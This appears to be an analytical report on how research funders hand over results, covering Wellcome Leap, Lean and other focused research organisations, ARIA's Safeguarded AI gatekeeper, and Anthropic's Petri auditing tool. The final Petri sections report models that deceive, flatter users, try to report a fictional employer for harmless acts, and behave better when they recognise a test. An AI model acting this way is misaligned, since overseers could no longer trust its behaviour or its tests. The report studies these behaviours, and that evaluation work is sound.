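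This is good scientific progress, but four years after the monkey study the inventors were testing a redesigned vaccine in mice. The monkey study had shown that the vaccine could protect animals, but had not shown that it would be easy to manufacture. By April 2026 the human trial was at least 16 months late, which nearly cancels out the 18 months that Bjorkman thought Leap had saved. In 2022 Leap had suggested that the faster work could bring full-scale production forward by three to four years. It is too early to check that forecast, but it now looks optimistic.

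GBP511 had a more practical starting point, the technology behind a COVID-19 vaccine that the South Korean company SK bioscience developed and regulators first approved in 2022. CEPI has supported GBP511 with about $65 million, more than twice the maximum it offered for mosaic-8. It has also stopped funding at least one other coronavirus candidate, from the US company Codiak BioSciences. Backing several vaccines and dropping some makes sense for an organisation that wants one that works, whoever invented it. But a charity handing over a single result may find that even a rich and willing recipient ends up preferring something else.

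### Q4Bio: one prize and no finished tool

Leap's quantum computing programme, Q4Bio, launched in 2023 and ended in April 2026 without a product to hand over. Quantum computers use units called qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and may one day simulate molecules too complicated for ordinary computers. Leap wanted to know whether they could give a provable advantage on problems in biology and health.

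It set aside $40 million for research and up to $10 million for prizes. A team could win $5 million by beating the best methods for ordinary computers. It also offered $2 million to each team that ran its application on a quantum computer with more than 50 qubits, using a program roughly 1,000 to 10,000 steps deep, and showed a clear path to a later advantage. After 30 months, Wellcome Leap announced that one of the six finalists had won $2 million and none had won the $5 million prize. The winning team, led by the software company Algorithmiq with support from IBM and the Cleveland Clinic, had calculated properties of a light-activated cancer drug by combining quantum and ordinary computing.

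Leap wrote the rules and announced the result, so this isn't independent confirmation. But Leap had good reason to want a grand prize winner, and its account is more believable because it didn't announce one.

Q4Bio hasn't really reached the adoption gap, because no hospital or drug company could yet use its results to do something better than before. The programme mainly produced knowledge, and its director, Shihan Sajeed, said the field now had a clearer idea of where quantum computing could create value and "where it cannot". Companies and funders can use a finding like that as soon as they read it, and nobody has to maintain it. But someone will have to adapt Q4Bio's software as the machines improve. Algorithmiq has a commercial reason to do this, while a university group will probably need another grant.

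Leap expects to launch a follow-on programme and is looking for partners. Unlike much of Uzima's money, this would be ordinary research funding rather than bridge funding, because it is still unclear whether quantum computers can help. It is also less urgent, since other organisations are building better quantum computers anyway and Leap could reasonably wait for the hardware to improve.

### The showcase and the transition grants

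Leap also tries to find others to take up its results more systematically. On 13 and 14 January 2026 it held a showcase in San Francisco, in the same week as the J.P. Morgan healthcare conference, a large annual gathering of investors and health companies. Wellcome Leap's *Emerging Breakthroughs* gives the total as ten teams from five programmes, but the page lists eleven teams. Maternitec was developing a wearable device that tracks a baby's movements in the womb. Grendel had a game-like simulator for training surgeons, and Keysuite had a cheap kit for keyhole surgery that local workshops could make and repair. Medicines360 presented its pregnancy tests. Leap asked interested people to write to a "transitions" email address.

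An event for investors suits some of these products better than others. Maternitec could sell its tracker directly to expectant parents, at least in rich countries. Keysuite's most obvious customers are hospitals with very little money, so a health ministry or an aid agency may be more useful to it than a venture capital firm. The teams' descriptions are short sales pitches without trial results or regulatory approvals, so an invitation to the showcase isn't evidence that a product works.

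Leap's tax filings show that it also pays for handovers directly. Kindora, a company that helps charities find grants, lists 50 of Leap's grants in its profile *Wellcome Leap*, eight of them labelled "transition". The profile dates the grants to 2025, but its totals match Leap's filing for the year to September 2024.

| Recipient | Programme | Transition grant |
|---|---|---|
| University of Cape Town | Delta Tissue (predicting how disease progresses) | $1,447,647 |
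| University of Pennsylvania | R3 (making RNA medicines) | $1,084,383 |
| DNA Script | R3 | $1,082,816 |
| Centillion Technology | R3 | $1,033,711 |
| Brinkworth Design | 1kD (early child development) | $987,457 |
| Brigham and Women's Hospital | Multi-Channel Psych (treating depression) | $720,696 |
| Trestle Biotherapeutics | HOPE (bioengineered kidneys) | $669,484 |
| RiboPro | R3 | $648,325 |

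The eight grants total about $7.7 million, 13% of the value of the 50 grants Kindora lists. The true total may be somewhat higher, because the list leaves out nearly a fifth of the $71 million Kindora reports as Leap's annual giving. None of the eight was for In Utero, whose teams were still receiving research grants.

This is a real commitment to bridge funding, which many research funders don't offer, but the sums are small for medicine. The average, slightly less than $1 million, might keep a small team together for about a year or pay for advice on regulation, but the clinical trials of the meningitis vaccine alone cost about $37 million. The filings also give only the label, so outsiders can't tell whether a recipient spent the money on finding customers, preparing an application to a regulator or doing more research.

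The same filing lists ordinary research grants as well as transition grants to RiboPro and Centillion, which build machines for making RNA medicines. Leap therefore seems to start paying for some handovers while the research is still under way, as Prabhakar recommends. Both companies were at the San Francisco showcase more than a year later, and Centillion still described its machine as something it was "advancing".

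## Lean and other focused research organisations: shared tools with users but no obvious payer

Most of the products that Wellcome Leap tried to pass on could one day have a paying customer, such as a hospital or an insurer. Research tools often can't count on one. Thousands of people may rely on a free dataset or piece of software without paying for it. Focused research organisations (FROs) exist to build such tools. An FRO is a non-profit with 10 to 30 full-time staff and funding for about five years. It puts the whole team in one new organisation that works much like a start-up, whereas an ARPA-style programme contracts the work out.

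In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (2020), Rodriques and Marblestone asked the US government to create 16 focused research organisations, at $25–75 million each over five to seven years. They argued that universities reward individual credit, which discourages large teams. Companies are good at teamwork but have little reason to build something their rivals can use for free.

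Charities tried focused research organisations (FROs) before the government did. In 2021 Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that helps to start FROs and finds donors for them. Its *About us* page reports almost $400 million raised from more than 30 donors for almost a dozen FROs. Convergent still exists after an FRO closes, as Wellcome Leap does after a programme ends, but it has to find a donor each time it wants to continue any of the work.

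### How an FRO is supposed to end

The 2020 proposal included instructions for closing an FRO. The table compares them with later practice, as described in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) and Convergent Research's *Get involved*. The last row also draws on *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, the Federation of American Scientists' December 2025 interview with Rodriques and Marblestone.

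| Instruction in 2020 | Practice since 2021 |
|---|---|
| Define the end point and exit in advance | Teams plan early for a lasting home in a foundation, a public body or a company |
| Bring likely users together as the FRO closes | A committee of outside experts advises each FRO on dissemination while it is running |
| License the results or release them publicly | Many open datasets and programs; researchers keep free use even if a company gets a licence |
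| Set up companies, public projects or facilities to host the results | A few new non-profits by the end of 2025, with the first major commercial spin-outs expected soon |

Consulting outsiders while the team can still change its design is clearly better than holding a closing meeting. The founders also learned that a tool needs active users, not just a working prototype, before it can speed up research. They have become less strict about time. Rodriques told the interviewer that three or seven years would be fine if the mission required it.

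Funding for upkeep has received less attention. The 2020 proposal mentioned facilities that would "host and maintain" datasets and tools, but its budget of roughly $1 billion was for the FROs themselves. Few FROs have reached their planned end, so there is little experience to draw on, and most public information about their exits comes from people who promote the model.

### What Lean does and who uses it

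Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user would state the claim, write the numbers as 2m and 2n, and show that they add up to 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to check a 500-page proof by hand, but must still check that the theorem, as written in Lean, means what its author claims.

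Mathematicians use Lean to build Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics. According to the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, more than 300 of them had contributed by June 2024, and the library contained 1.56 million lines of code. Lean also has industrial users. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, lists several at Amazon Web Services, including Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what.

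AI companies can also use Lean to train language models. A model can write a convincing proof with a subtle mistake that may take an expert hours to find, but Lean rejects the proof automatically. A company can therefore have a model attempt a huge number of problems and reward it only for correct proofs, without paying mathematicians to grade them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard a year later. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote out its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, entirely in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, said they also had Lean-checked proofs.

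### Who pays for Lean

Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich started the Lean FRO in the summer of 2023. Lean FRO (2023) named its first donors as Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin, and described a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining. The Simons gift was $5 million. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, who runs the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). Half went to the Lean FRO and half to the Mathlib Initiative, a separate project at Renaissance Philanthropy set up to run the Mathlib library more professionally.

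According to de Moura's slides, the Lean FRO's half of Gerko's gift is for a three-year project to build a better user interface. The gift pays mainly for new features rather than routine maintenance.

Companies have contributed much less money, at least publicly. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls Lean "the backbone of our mission". AWS employs de Moura, who is also the Lean FRO's chief architect, so it presumably pays for some of the most expert work on Lean. Over several years, that work could easily be worth more than Harmonic's gift. AWS and the OpenAI Foundation are also on Convergent's donor list, but it doesn't show which FROs they support.

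Some users contribute work instead of money. Google DeepMind set up a public catalogue of unsolved conjectures written in Lean, and outside programmers propose changes to the language. The Lean FRO is grateful for this help but warns that it can't hand over everything, because some critical components require deep knowledge of Lean. The FRO's developers have to choose between training volunteers and doing the work themselves.

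AI companies also add to the work. The Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 describes AI-generated proofs as a major source of use for two of its automatic proof tools. The developers now have to write error messages that suit AI agents as well as people. "Customers" have asked for every copy of Lean to include software that connects it to agents, and the team intends to turn its preview version of that software into a finished product. The team is also adding checks to the kernel and encouraging outsiders to write independent ones, because an error there could make Lean accept a false theorem. Such an error would matter more as more people rely on Lean to judge AI output.

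The Lean FRO will disband after five years and become a non-profit foundation, following the example of the programming language Rust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). That puts the change in about mid-2028, roughly when the money for the interface project should also run out. The plan for the current six months covers software in detail but includes nothing on the foundation or its funding. This may mean little, since the plan is a technical document and the team could be talking to possible members privately. But companies and charities need time to approve regular payments, and less than two years remain.

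### Why every user can wait for another to pay

Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the future foundation needs 20 people at $150,000 each, or $3 million a year, and ten companies each gain $1 million a year from a well-maintained Lean. The staffing assumption is close to the current size of the Lean FRO team, which Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, listed as 22 people in his 2025 lecture slides. Together the companies would gain $10 million a year from $3 million of spending, so the work would be worth doing.

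However, no single company would spend $3 million to gain $1 million. If the ten split the bill equally, each would pay $300,000 and come out $700,000 ahead. But a company that dropped out could keep its $300,000 and still use Lean, as long as the others kept paying. If they all reason this way, they lose a tool worth more than three times what it costs. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Maintaining AI evaluation software such as Inspect raises the same problem.

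Harmonic's donation happens to equal one company's share in this example. A single gift of that size would cover about five weeks of the budget. Ten companies giving that much every year would cover the full budget.

Charging for Lean would be a poor way to fund it. The software is open source, so anyone may copy it, and mathematicians who had to pay might stop contributing to Mathlib, which accounts for much of Lean's value to the companies.

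In theory, free-riding leads users to pay too little in total for a shared tool and to favour the parts they need themselves. A company whose product depends on Lean might still pay a large share rather than see it decay, and Harmonic and AWS have both contributed. The pattern so far roughly fits the theory, although three years of generous donations have also given companies little reason to pay more.

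AI could lower the cost of developing and maintaining Lean. The Lean FRO has decided not to build tools for finding bugs in Lean programs, because AI agents are already very good at it. But if maintenance becomes cheap enough, each company might maintain its own version of Lean. The company's products would keep working, but the versions would become increasingly different. Other people would also find a proof less convincing if only a company's private copy of Lean had checked it.

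### A spin-out company and a free dataset

Forest Neurotech, an FRO formed in Los Angeles in 2023, has found investors for its technology. It develops ultrasound devices that can sense and influence activity across the brain without penetrating it. Its donors, listed on Business Wire in 2024, included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the investor Ken Griffin's charity. By January 2026 it had a commercial spin-off, Merge Labs, whose founders include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs* reports that the company raised $252 million, at least five times what Convergent expects a whole FRO to cost. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it had joined the company's first funding round.

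Several of Merge's founders are also affiliated with Forest, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs*. This overlap should help know-how move to the company, as transferring staff did when DARPA passed its missile-defence work to the Army. It also presumably gives some people at Forest a financial interest in what the non-profit licenses to Merge, and on what terms.

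The FRO, Forest, is continuing as a non-profit and working with its spin-off, Merge, while an early safety trial of Forest's device runs in Britain. Merge also plans work in molecular engineering and had not named an application when it launched, so it may end up selling something quite different from a research instrument. Convergent's policy keeps FRO inventions free for academics to use, but a laboratory still needs someone to build the device, repair it and supply parts, and Merge may not find that worthwhile.

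EvE Bio, in Durham, North Carolina, is producing a dataset instead. It began a five-year mission in 2023 to find the unintended targets of existing drugs, meaning the proteins a drug affects besides the one it was designed for. Such a target may explain a side effect or suggest a new use. The team tests drugs consistently against many proteins and also publishes the negative results, which researchers need to train models that predict how a new drug will behave. EvE Bio's *The Pharmome Map* places the results in the public domain on Hugging Face, a company's website for sharing AI models and data. New batches appear about every two months.

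A dataset is easier to leave behind than software, because storing the files costs little and a careful measurement of how a drug affects a protein should remain useful for decades. Adding new drugs, however, requires a laboratory. If nobody runs one after EvE closes, scientists will still be able to download its dataset, but it will cover a shrinking share of the drugs that patients take.

No public body appears to have agreed to take over the dataset. A public archive could protect the files if Hugging Face changed its policies, but it would probably not pay for new experiments. EvE also has a commercial sponsor, the drug-information company DrugBank. A company like that might pay for more testing, but it would have reason to want exclusive or early access to the new results.

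### Foundations and membership fees

The intended solution for Lean is a foundation, which would give the language a neutral owner. Neutrality matters because competing AI companies would be uneasy about relying on a proof checker that one of them controlled. But a foundation still needs income. The Haskell Foundation, which supports another programming language, reorganised in 2026 around a part-time employee who would look for funding. Its board would take on much of the executive director's former work, and one community member worried about how much would fall to volunteers.

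Fees and sponsorship can help, but often don't raise enough to pay programmers. The Plone Foundation, which supports free software for running websites, expected almost $7,000 from one donation scheme in 2026, on top of its sponsorships. Its main costs were short gatherings of developers, travel, servers, software licences and marketing, rather than salaries. OpenRefine, a free tool for cleaning up messy data, needs $140,000–160,000 a year to keep one general-purpose developer. The project reported in *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) that it was increasingly unlikely to find the money. Funders preferred well-defined technical projects with milestones, and the Sloan Foundation, one of Lean's first donors, had turned down OpenRefine's initial approach.

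Lean has richer users than Haskell, Plone or OpenRefine. Its foundation could probably fund itself with fees from a few AI companies, but they might then expect it to put their requests ahead of those from mathematicians and teachers. The foundation could limit their influence by capping each member's share of the votes.

The foundation could also ask for pledges that become binding only when the total reaches, say, $3 million a year for five years. A company wouldn't have to worry about paying alone, and it couldn't leave after the first year. Some would still hold out, hoping the others would reach the total without them. The method works best when every large user knows that its pledge is needed, so having only a few rich users might help.

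### Tech Labs: public money for new organisations

The US government has adopted a version of the 2020 proposal. In December 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of basic research outside medicine, announced a scheme called Tech Labs, worth up to $1 billion. By May 2026 it had renamed the scheme X-Labs and raised the amount to $1.5 billion over ten years. NSF wants independent teams to take technologies from early prototypes to "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment".

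The NSF call for proposals offers selected teams up to $1.5 million for a preparatory phase and then up to $50 million a year. If every team received the maximum, the average annual budget of $150 million would support only three at a time, though many will presumably need less. For scientific instruments, one of the first topics, NSF scheduled the preparatory phase to begin in November 2026 and the main phase in August 2027. The main phase lasts two to three years, and NSF intends to renew the teams that do well. NSF was still leaving the ownership of inventions and the design of milestones to negotiation with each team when Rock-Torcivia (2026) covered its public briefings in *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered*.

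X-Labs could replace charities as the main funder of new FROs in the United States. In Britain, ARIA (2026) is backing two, Meridial and Echo Labs. Neither development helps a finished tool much. The other X-Labs topics for 2026 are quantum hardware, AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics", so Lean has no obvious place to apply. The emphasis on private investment also suits a company like Merge much better than a free proof checker. Before NSF had settled the details, Rodriques urged it to support open-source tools and other public goods, because companies already do commercial development well. A scheme that followed this advice but paid only for building new tools would still leave upkeep unfunded, and each successful team would eventually need the regular funding that Lean is looking for now.

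## Safeguarded AI: a programme whose expected adopter did not appear

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government agency, but like a charity it has no procurement customer. It is funded by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), and that department doesn't run power grids, water systems or AI companies that could use what ARIA's teams produce. ARIA's £59 million programme Safeguarded AI follows the ARPA model closely and is due to end in late 2027. Unlike Lean, which already had users when its developers began looking for lasting funding, Safeguarded AI depended on adopters who had yet to come forward, namely governments and companies that would agree to deploy powerful AI only in a way the programme had shown to be safe.

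### How the gatekeeper was meant to work

Companies usually check an AI model by asking it a long list of questions, or by having skilled people try to make it misbehave. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, objected in its original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), that these methods can reveal a problem but give little assurance when they find none, because nobody can try everything. He wanted a proof that covered every situation within a defined range.

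One of the plan's possible uses was balancing an electricity grid, which would have worked roughly like this:

1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid with help from AI. It describes how demand varies, for instance, and what happens when a power line fails. People audit the model, because everything else depends on it.
2. They use the model to write a safety specification. In Dalrymple's example, the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
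3. An AI system proposes actions, such as increasing the output of a particular power station.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that these actions meet the specification. A small checking program accepts or rejects the proof, and only actions that pass can reach the grid.

Dalrymple called this safeguard a "gatekeeper". The proof could cover the whole AI system before anyone switched it on, or the checker could examine each action as it came and hand control to a simpler backup system if the action failed the check or the check took too long. As with Lean, nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof.

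Dalrymple hoped to show by the end of the programme that such a system could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field, for a use worth billions of pounds.

### An agreement that nobody in the programme could sign

A grid operator would have been the natural adopter of a grid controller, but Dalrymple's larger ambition was for the demonstrations to create a scientific consensus. The "players" in AI development could then agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with proven safety limits. The plan doesn't name these players, but they would have had to include frontier AI companies in several countries and the governments with authority over them, since Dalrymple wanted rivals to be able to check one another's compliance with international norms.

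Dalrymple modelled the decision as a game between two players, who each choose either the safe design or mainstream AI. He assumed that mainstream AI ends in disaster half the time and the safe design 0.6% of the time. If only one player chooses the safe design, that player has a 5% chance of winning the race. A player who loses to a mainstream rival that avoids disaster gets a tenth of the winner's value. He also assumed that, for ten years, the safe design yields only about 17% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. The table gives a player's expected result, where 0 is a disaster and 1 is winning the race with mainstream AI without a disaster.

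| | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If each player expects the other to choose the safe design, neither gains by switching. But the same is true if each expects the other to choose mainstream AI, so they can end up with 0.28 each when both could have had 0.66. With these figures, a player should choose the safe design only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that the other will do the same.

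The result also depends heavily on the assumed 50% risk of disaster. Under the same formulas, a player who puts that risk below about 34% does better with mainstream AI whatever the other player chooses. Good research could improve the odds of an agreement by making the safe design more valuable or quicker to develop. But it couldn't make rival companies or governments trust each other, and it would do little to settle their disagreement about how dangerous mainstream AI is.

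The Gates Foundation had a signed memorandum with the Indian government three years before it handed over the first Avahan projects. Safeguarded AI had no comparable commitment from anyone who could have put its main idea into practice. ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with the UK's AI safety institute in July 2025, but the institute can't decide how companies deploy their models.

### Objections to the original plan

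Dalrymple acknowledged that other researchers commonly considered such guarantees either impossible or impractical, and organised the programme around answering three objections.

The most basic objection is that nobody can write down mathematically what it means to be safe in the real world. A model of the grid might leave out a software fault or a saboteur, and a proof would not cover anything the model omits. Dalrymple replied that experts could build up and correct the models gradually with AI assistance. The models would allow for unknown probabilities as well as known ones, and monitors would raise an alarm when incoming data stopped matching the models.

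This is a reasonable answer for a power grid. But Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be in fields that scientists already understood well and could in principle predict, which rules out much of what people use chatbots for. A method suited to narrow engineering problems was supposed to become the only acceptable way to use the most powerful AI. The 17% figure in the game shows that Dalrymple expected this to be expensive, and companies would have had to accept that cost for years.

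Sceptics also doubted that verified AI could compete economically. ARIA planned to answer them by using simulation to train a controller that had proven safety limits and still outperformed unverified ones. The controller was to come from the programme's machine-learning work, which ARIA later cancelled.

The remaining objection was that the economy would adopt mainstream AI even if a verified alternative worked. Dalrymple wanted to answer this by getting an organisation to keep a verified system in regular use. After feedback on the first version of the plan, ARIA brought forward its funding for applications so that teams could find out early what users needed. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains. Another, described by the University of Oxford (2025), planned to work with industry on checking AI that analyses business processes.

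This was the kind of early contact with users that Speculative Technologies recommends, and it could well have produced tools that people wanted. But it wouldn't have brought the larger agreement much closer, because a drug distributor's use of a verified scheduling tool doesn't stop an AI company from releasing an unsafe model.

### What changed between November 2025 and May 2026

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to carry out the machine-learning work and offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it stopped the selection. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the programme would probably have chosen none of the teams, because general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology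 officer suggested stopping immediately, and its chief executive agreed. ARIA redirected the £18 million to the programme's open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

ARIA then cancelled the second round of applications, which would have covered uses such as energy and telecommunications, but let the first-round projects finish. It chose cybersecurity as the new focus. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Kathleen Fisher, who had created the HACMS programme at DARPA, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

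Ammann published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. One is that AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected. This mainly affected the research, since there was less point in paying a special team to develop abilities that AI companies would soon produce themselves. The other reason concerns adoption. Timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Dalrymple hadn't mentioned this second reason in the November interview, and Ammann spends only a sentence on it, so it is hard to tell whether particular governments or companies had rejected the idea or ARIA had lost hope of an agreement.

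Faster progress also made adoption harder. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If anyone can download a dangerous model, an agreement between a few leading developers can't keep it behind a gatekeeper. The original plan would have faced this problem even if those developers had been willing to sign.

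Safeguarded AI changed course before it had a usable gatekeeper to offer, so its original idea never reached the adoption gap. ARIA deserves credit for this, because if it had continued until the final demonstration, it might have discovered in late 2027 that nobody would require the result, with no money left for anything else.

### Three routes to use after 2027

Under the new plan, teams of AI agents would write software together with proofs that it meets its specification, and people would check the specifications. Ammann expects the results to reach users in three ways. Some teams will build verified components that organisations can use directly. Researchers and companies may build on the open-source tools after the programme closes. The demonstrations may change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies think is possible.

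HACMS is a reason to be cautious about the last of these. It had already produced a very convincing demonstration, yet Ammann admits in the open letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument". Ammann largely blames the time and expertise they require, which AI is now reducing. In a 2025 test on more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

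A new demonstration could therefore have more effect than HACMS did, because others could afford to copy it. But the models in that test started with a finished specification. Ammann concedes that writing a correct specification for a real system is still hard, so the cost of verified software may fall by less than the test results suggest.

Dalrymple expected frontier AI companies to be among the users of the open-source tools, which could help them train their models much as Lean already does. This is a much more realistic request than the original one, because it serves a company's own interests whatever its rivals do. However, a company could use the tools to train a model to program better without accepting any new limit on how it deploys that model. ARIA's tools will also have to offer something that Lean doesn't.

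Nobody has yet agreed to maintain the tools. Ammann lists maintenance among the programme's open questions, along with who will write the documentation, set standards, govern the project and attract contributors. The tools could easily face the same free-rider problem as Lean, with fewer existing users to ask for money.

The programme's results may also be hard for newcomers to take over. The theory teams are supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages, which should be able to describe anything from a computer program to a power grid. ARIA lists 22 theory projects and marks seven as closed. Those seven may simply have finished on schedule, but some of the people who understand the foundations best could be busy with other work by the time a maintainer needs their help.

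### Does cybersecurity provide a more definite adopter?

In May 2026 ARIA invited teams to build secure software components with machine-checked proofs. It offered £20 million in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), and later backed eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In the call, ARIA envisaged teams of two to four people working in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent red team to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose the next target.

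Adoption matters much more in this call than in most research funding. ARIA said it would judge teams partly on whether they had a credible path to deployment, and would reject projects without one. It offered introductions to cybersecurity specialists and critical infrastructure operators, and described their use of the components as the programme's "ultimate test of success". It may also give extra money to teams that are ready to move towards deployment.

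Cybersecurity has another advantage that ARIA doesn't stress. A water company that installs a verified gateway between its control systems and the internet is better protected even if no other company does the same. Unlike the players in Dalrymple's game, it doesn't have to guess what a rival or a foreign government will choose. ARIA also favours components that fit into existing systems, so an operator wouldn't have to rebuild its network first.

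However, even perfect software would leave an operator exposed to most of the damage from cyberattacks. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost, with phishing and compromised suppliers among the causes of the rest. The proofs also depend on the specification and on assumptions about the attacker, which is why ARIA is paying for a red team. An operator with a small security budget might reasonably spend it on staff training first.

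The new plan is more definite about the type of adopter, but ARIA doesn't appear to have named an operator that has promised to install or pay for a component. An introduction to a water company helps a research team but doesn't commit the company to anything. For Android, Google or the phone makers would probably decide. The British government could also become a customer. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported new public money in October 2026 that might suit this kind of work, though there is no sign yet that any of it will be spent on the programme's results.

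ARIA has given itself some power over results that nobody uses. Teams own the software they build, but must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team hasn't taken steps to sell or deploy its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. This should discourage teams from leaving useful work unused. But the projects run until the end of November 2027, so most of their deadlines will fall in late 2028, about a year after the programme closes.

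ARIA will still exist then, and it is recruiting a chief translation officer to help its results reach users. It could find another company to take over the rights, but that company would still need a customer. Releasing the code would let anyone use it, but someone would have to update it and, as with seL4, repair the proofs after each change.

ARIA also found more plausible adopters partly by asking less of them. Infrastructure operators can adopt the components without waiting for the original agreement. Verified software could protect hospitals and power grids from attackers who use AI, which would be well worth £59 million if it worked at scale. But it wouldn't do what the agreement was meant to do, which was to stop companies from deploying dangerous models.

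The programme has about a year left to turn likely users into committed ones. ARIA is still accepting proposals from new teams, but a team that starts in early 2027 will have less than a year to build something, get it through red-team testing and persuade an operator to use it. ARIA could reserve its extra deployment money for teams whose operator has committed in writing to test the component in its own systems and, if the test succeeds, to budget for its upkeep. Some good projects would probably miss out, as critics of DARPA's signature rule would predict. But these teams are building components for existing systems, so requiring a customer's signature is more reasonable here than it was for DARPA's most radical ideas.

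## Petri and the AI Safety Fund: frontier AI companies as adopters

Safeguarded AI's original plan needed frontier AI companies to accept limits on how they deploy their models. Companies take up a result much more readily when it helps with work they already do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checks each new model for bad behaviour. In 2025 researchers in its fellowship programme built Petri, a tool that automates much of this checking, and Anthropic has since used it on successive Claude models. In May 2026 Anthropic passed the tool to a non-profit so that outsiders would have more reason to trust the results.

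An AI company was already using Petri before the tool had an independent owner. Most researchers with philanthropic funding, by contrast, have to start with a test or method that no company has asked for. Some of them received grants from the AI Safety Fund, which four frontier AI companies helped pay for.

### How one model tests another

Anthropic released Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, as free software in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as an office assistant that finds evidence of fraud in its employer's files. An AI model called the auditor acts out the situation for the target, the model being tested. The auditor writes the messages, invents the emails and software tools, and responds to whatever the target does. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model,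 the judge, scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

Without a tool like Petri, researchers have to build each fake office themselves and read through everything the model did in it. Petri cuts the hands-on work of testing a new idea to minutes. In a first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models from several companies in 111 situations.

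People still need to read the transcripts. In some tests, models tried to report their fictional employer for acts that were explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspected that the models were partly following the familiar plot of a whistleblowing story. A score alone would have recorded the attempt but not how silly the accusation was.

### From a fellowship to routine use

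*Petri 2.0* (2026) credits both Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a separate programme that trains AI safety researchers, so not all of Petri's developers were ordinary Anthropic employees. But Anthropic, the future adopter, had already used similar auditing models on Claude 4. Its staff therefore knew from the start what such a tool had to do, and they could try it on unreleased models. Nobody had to persuade a regulator or find a budget in another organisation. By the handover in May 2026, Anthropic had used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

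The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, began using Petri almost as early. The institute used a pre-release version to build some of its tests of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later reported that Petri had become a major part of how the institute checks whether models would sabotage AI research.

It's harder to tell how much Anthropic's rivals use Petri. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's own mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and "adversarial auditing". A company with its own auditing methods may see little reason to switch to a competitor's. The best-documented adopters are Anthropic, which created Petri, and a government institute that worked with it before the release.

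### Models that notice they are being tested

Petri needed more work almost as soon as it was public, because many capable models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic tried to fix this in version 2.0, released in January 2026, by rewriting the situations to include more background detail and adding a filter that makes the auditor redo any message that looks implausible.

Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested, equivalent to a fall from 40 tests in 100 to about 21. Anthropic could count only the suspicions that models wrote down. It expected unspoken ones to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

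Greater realism also made the results harder to interpret. To make the temptations less obvious, the researchers placed them later in the conversation and surrounded them with dull material, and some models then overlooked them. A lower rate of bad behaviour in the new version could therefore partly reflect models missing the temptations rather than resisting them.

Version 3.0 added an optional component called Dish, which runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a company uses for its real product. This should make it much harder for a model to recognise a test. But outsiders will often need the company's help to use Dish fully, since they may not have that software.

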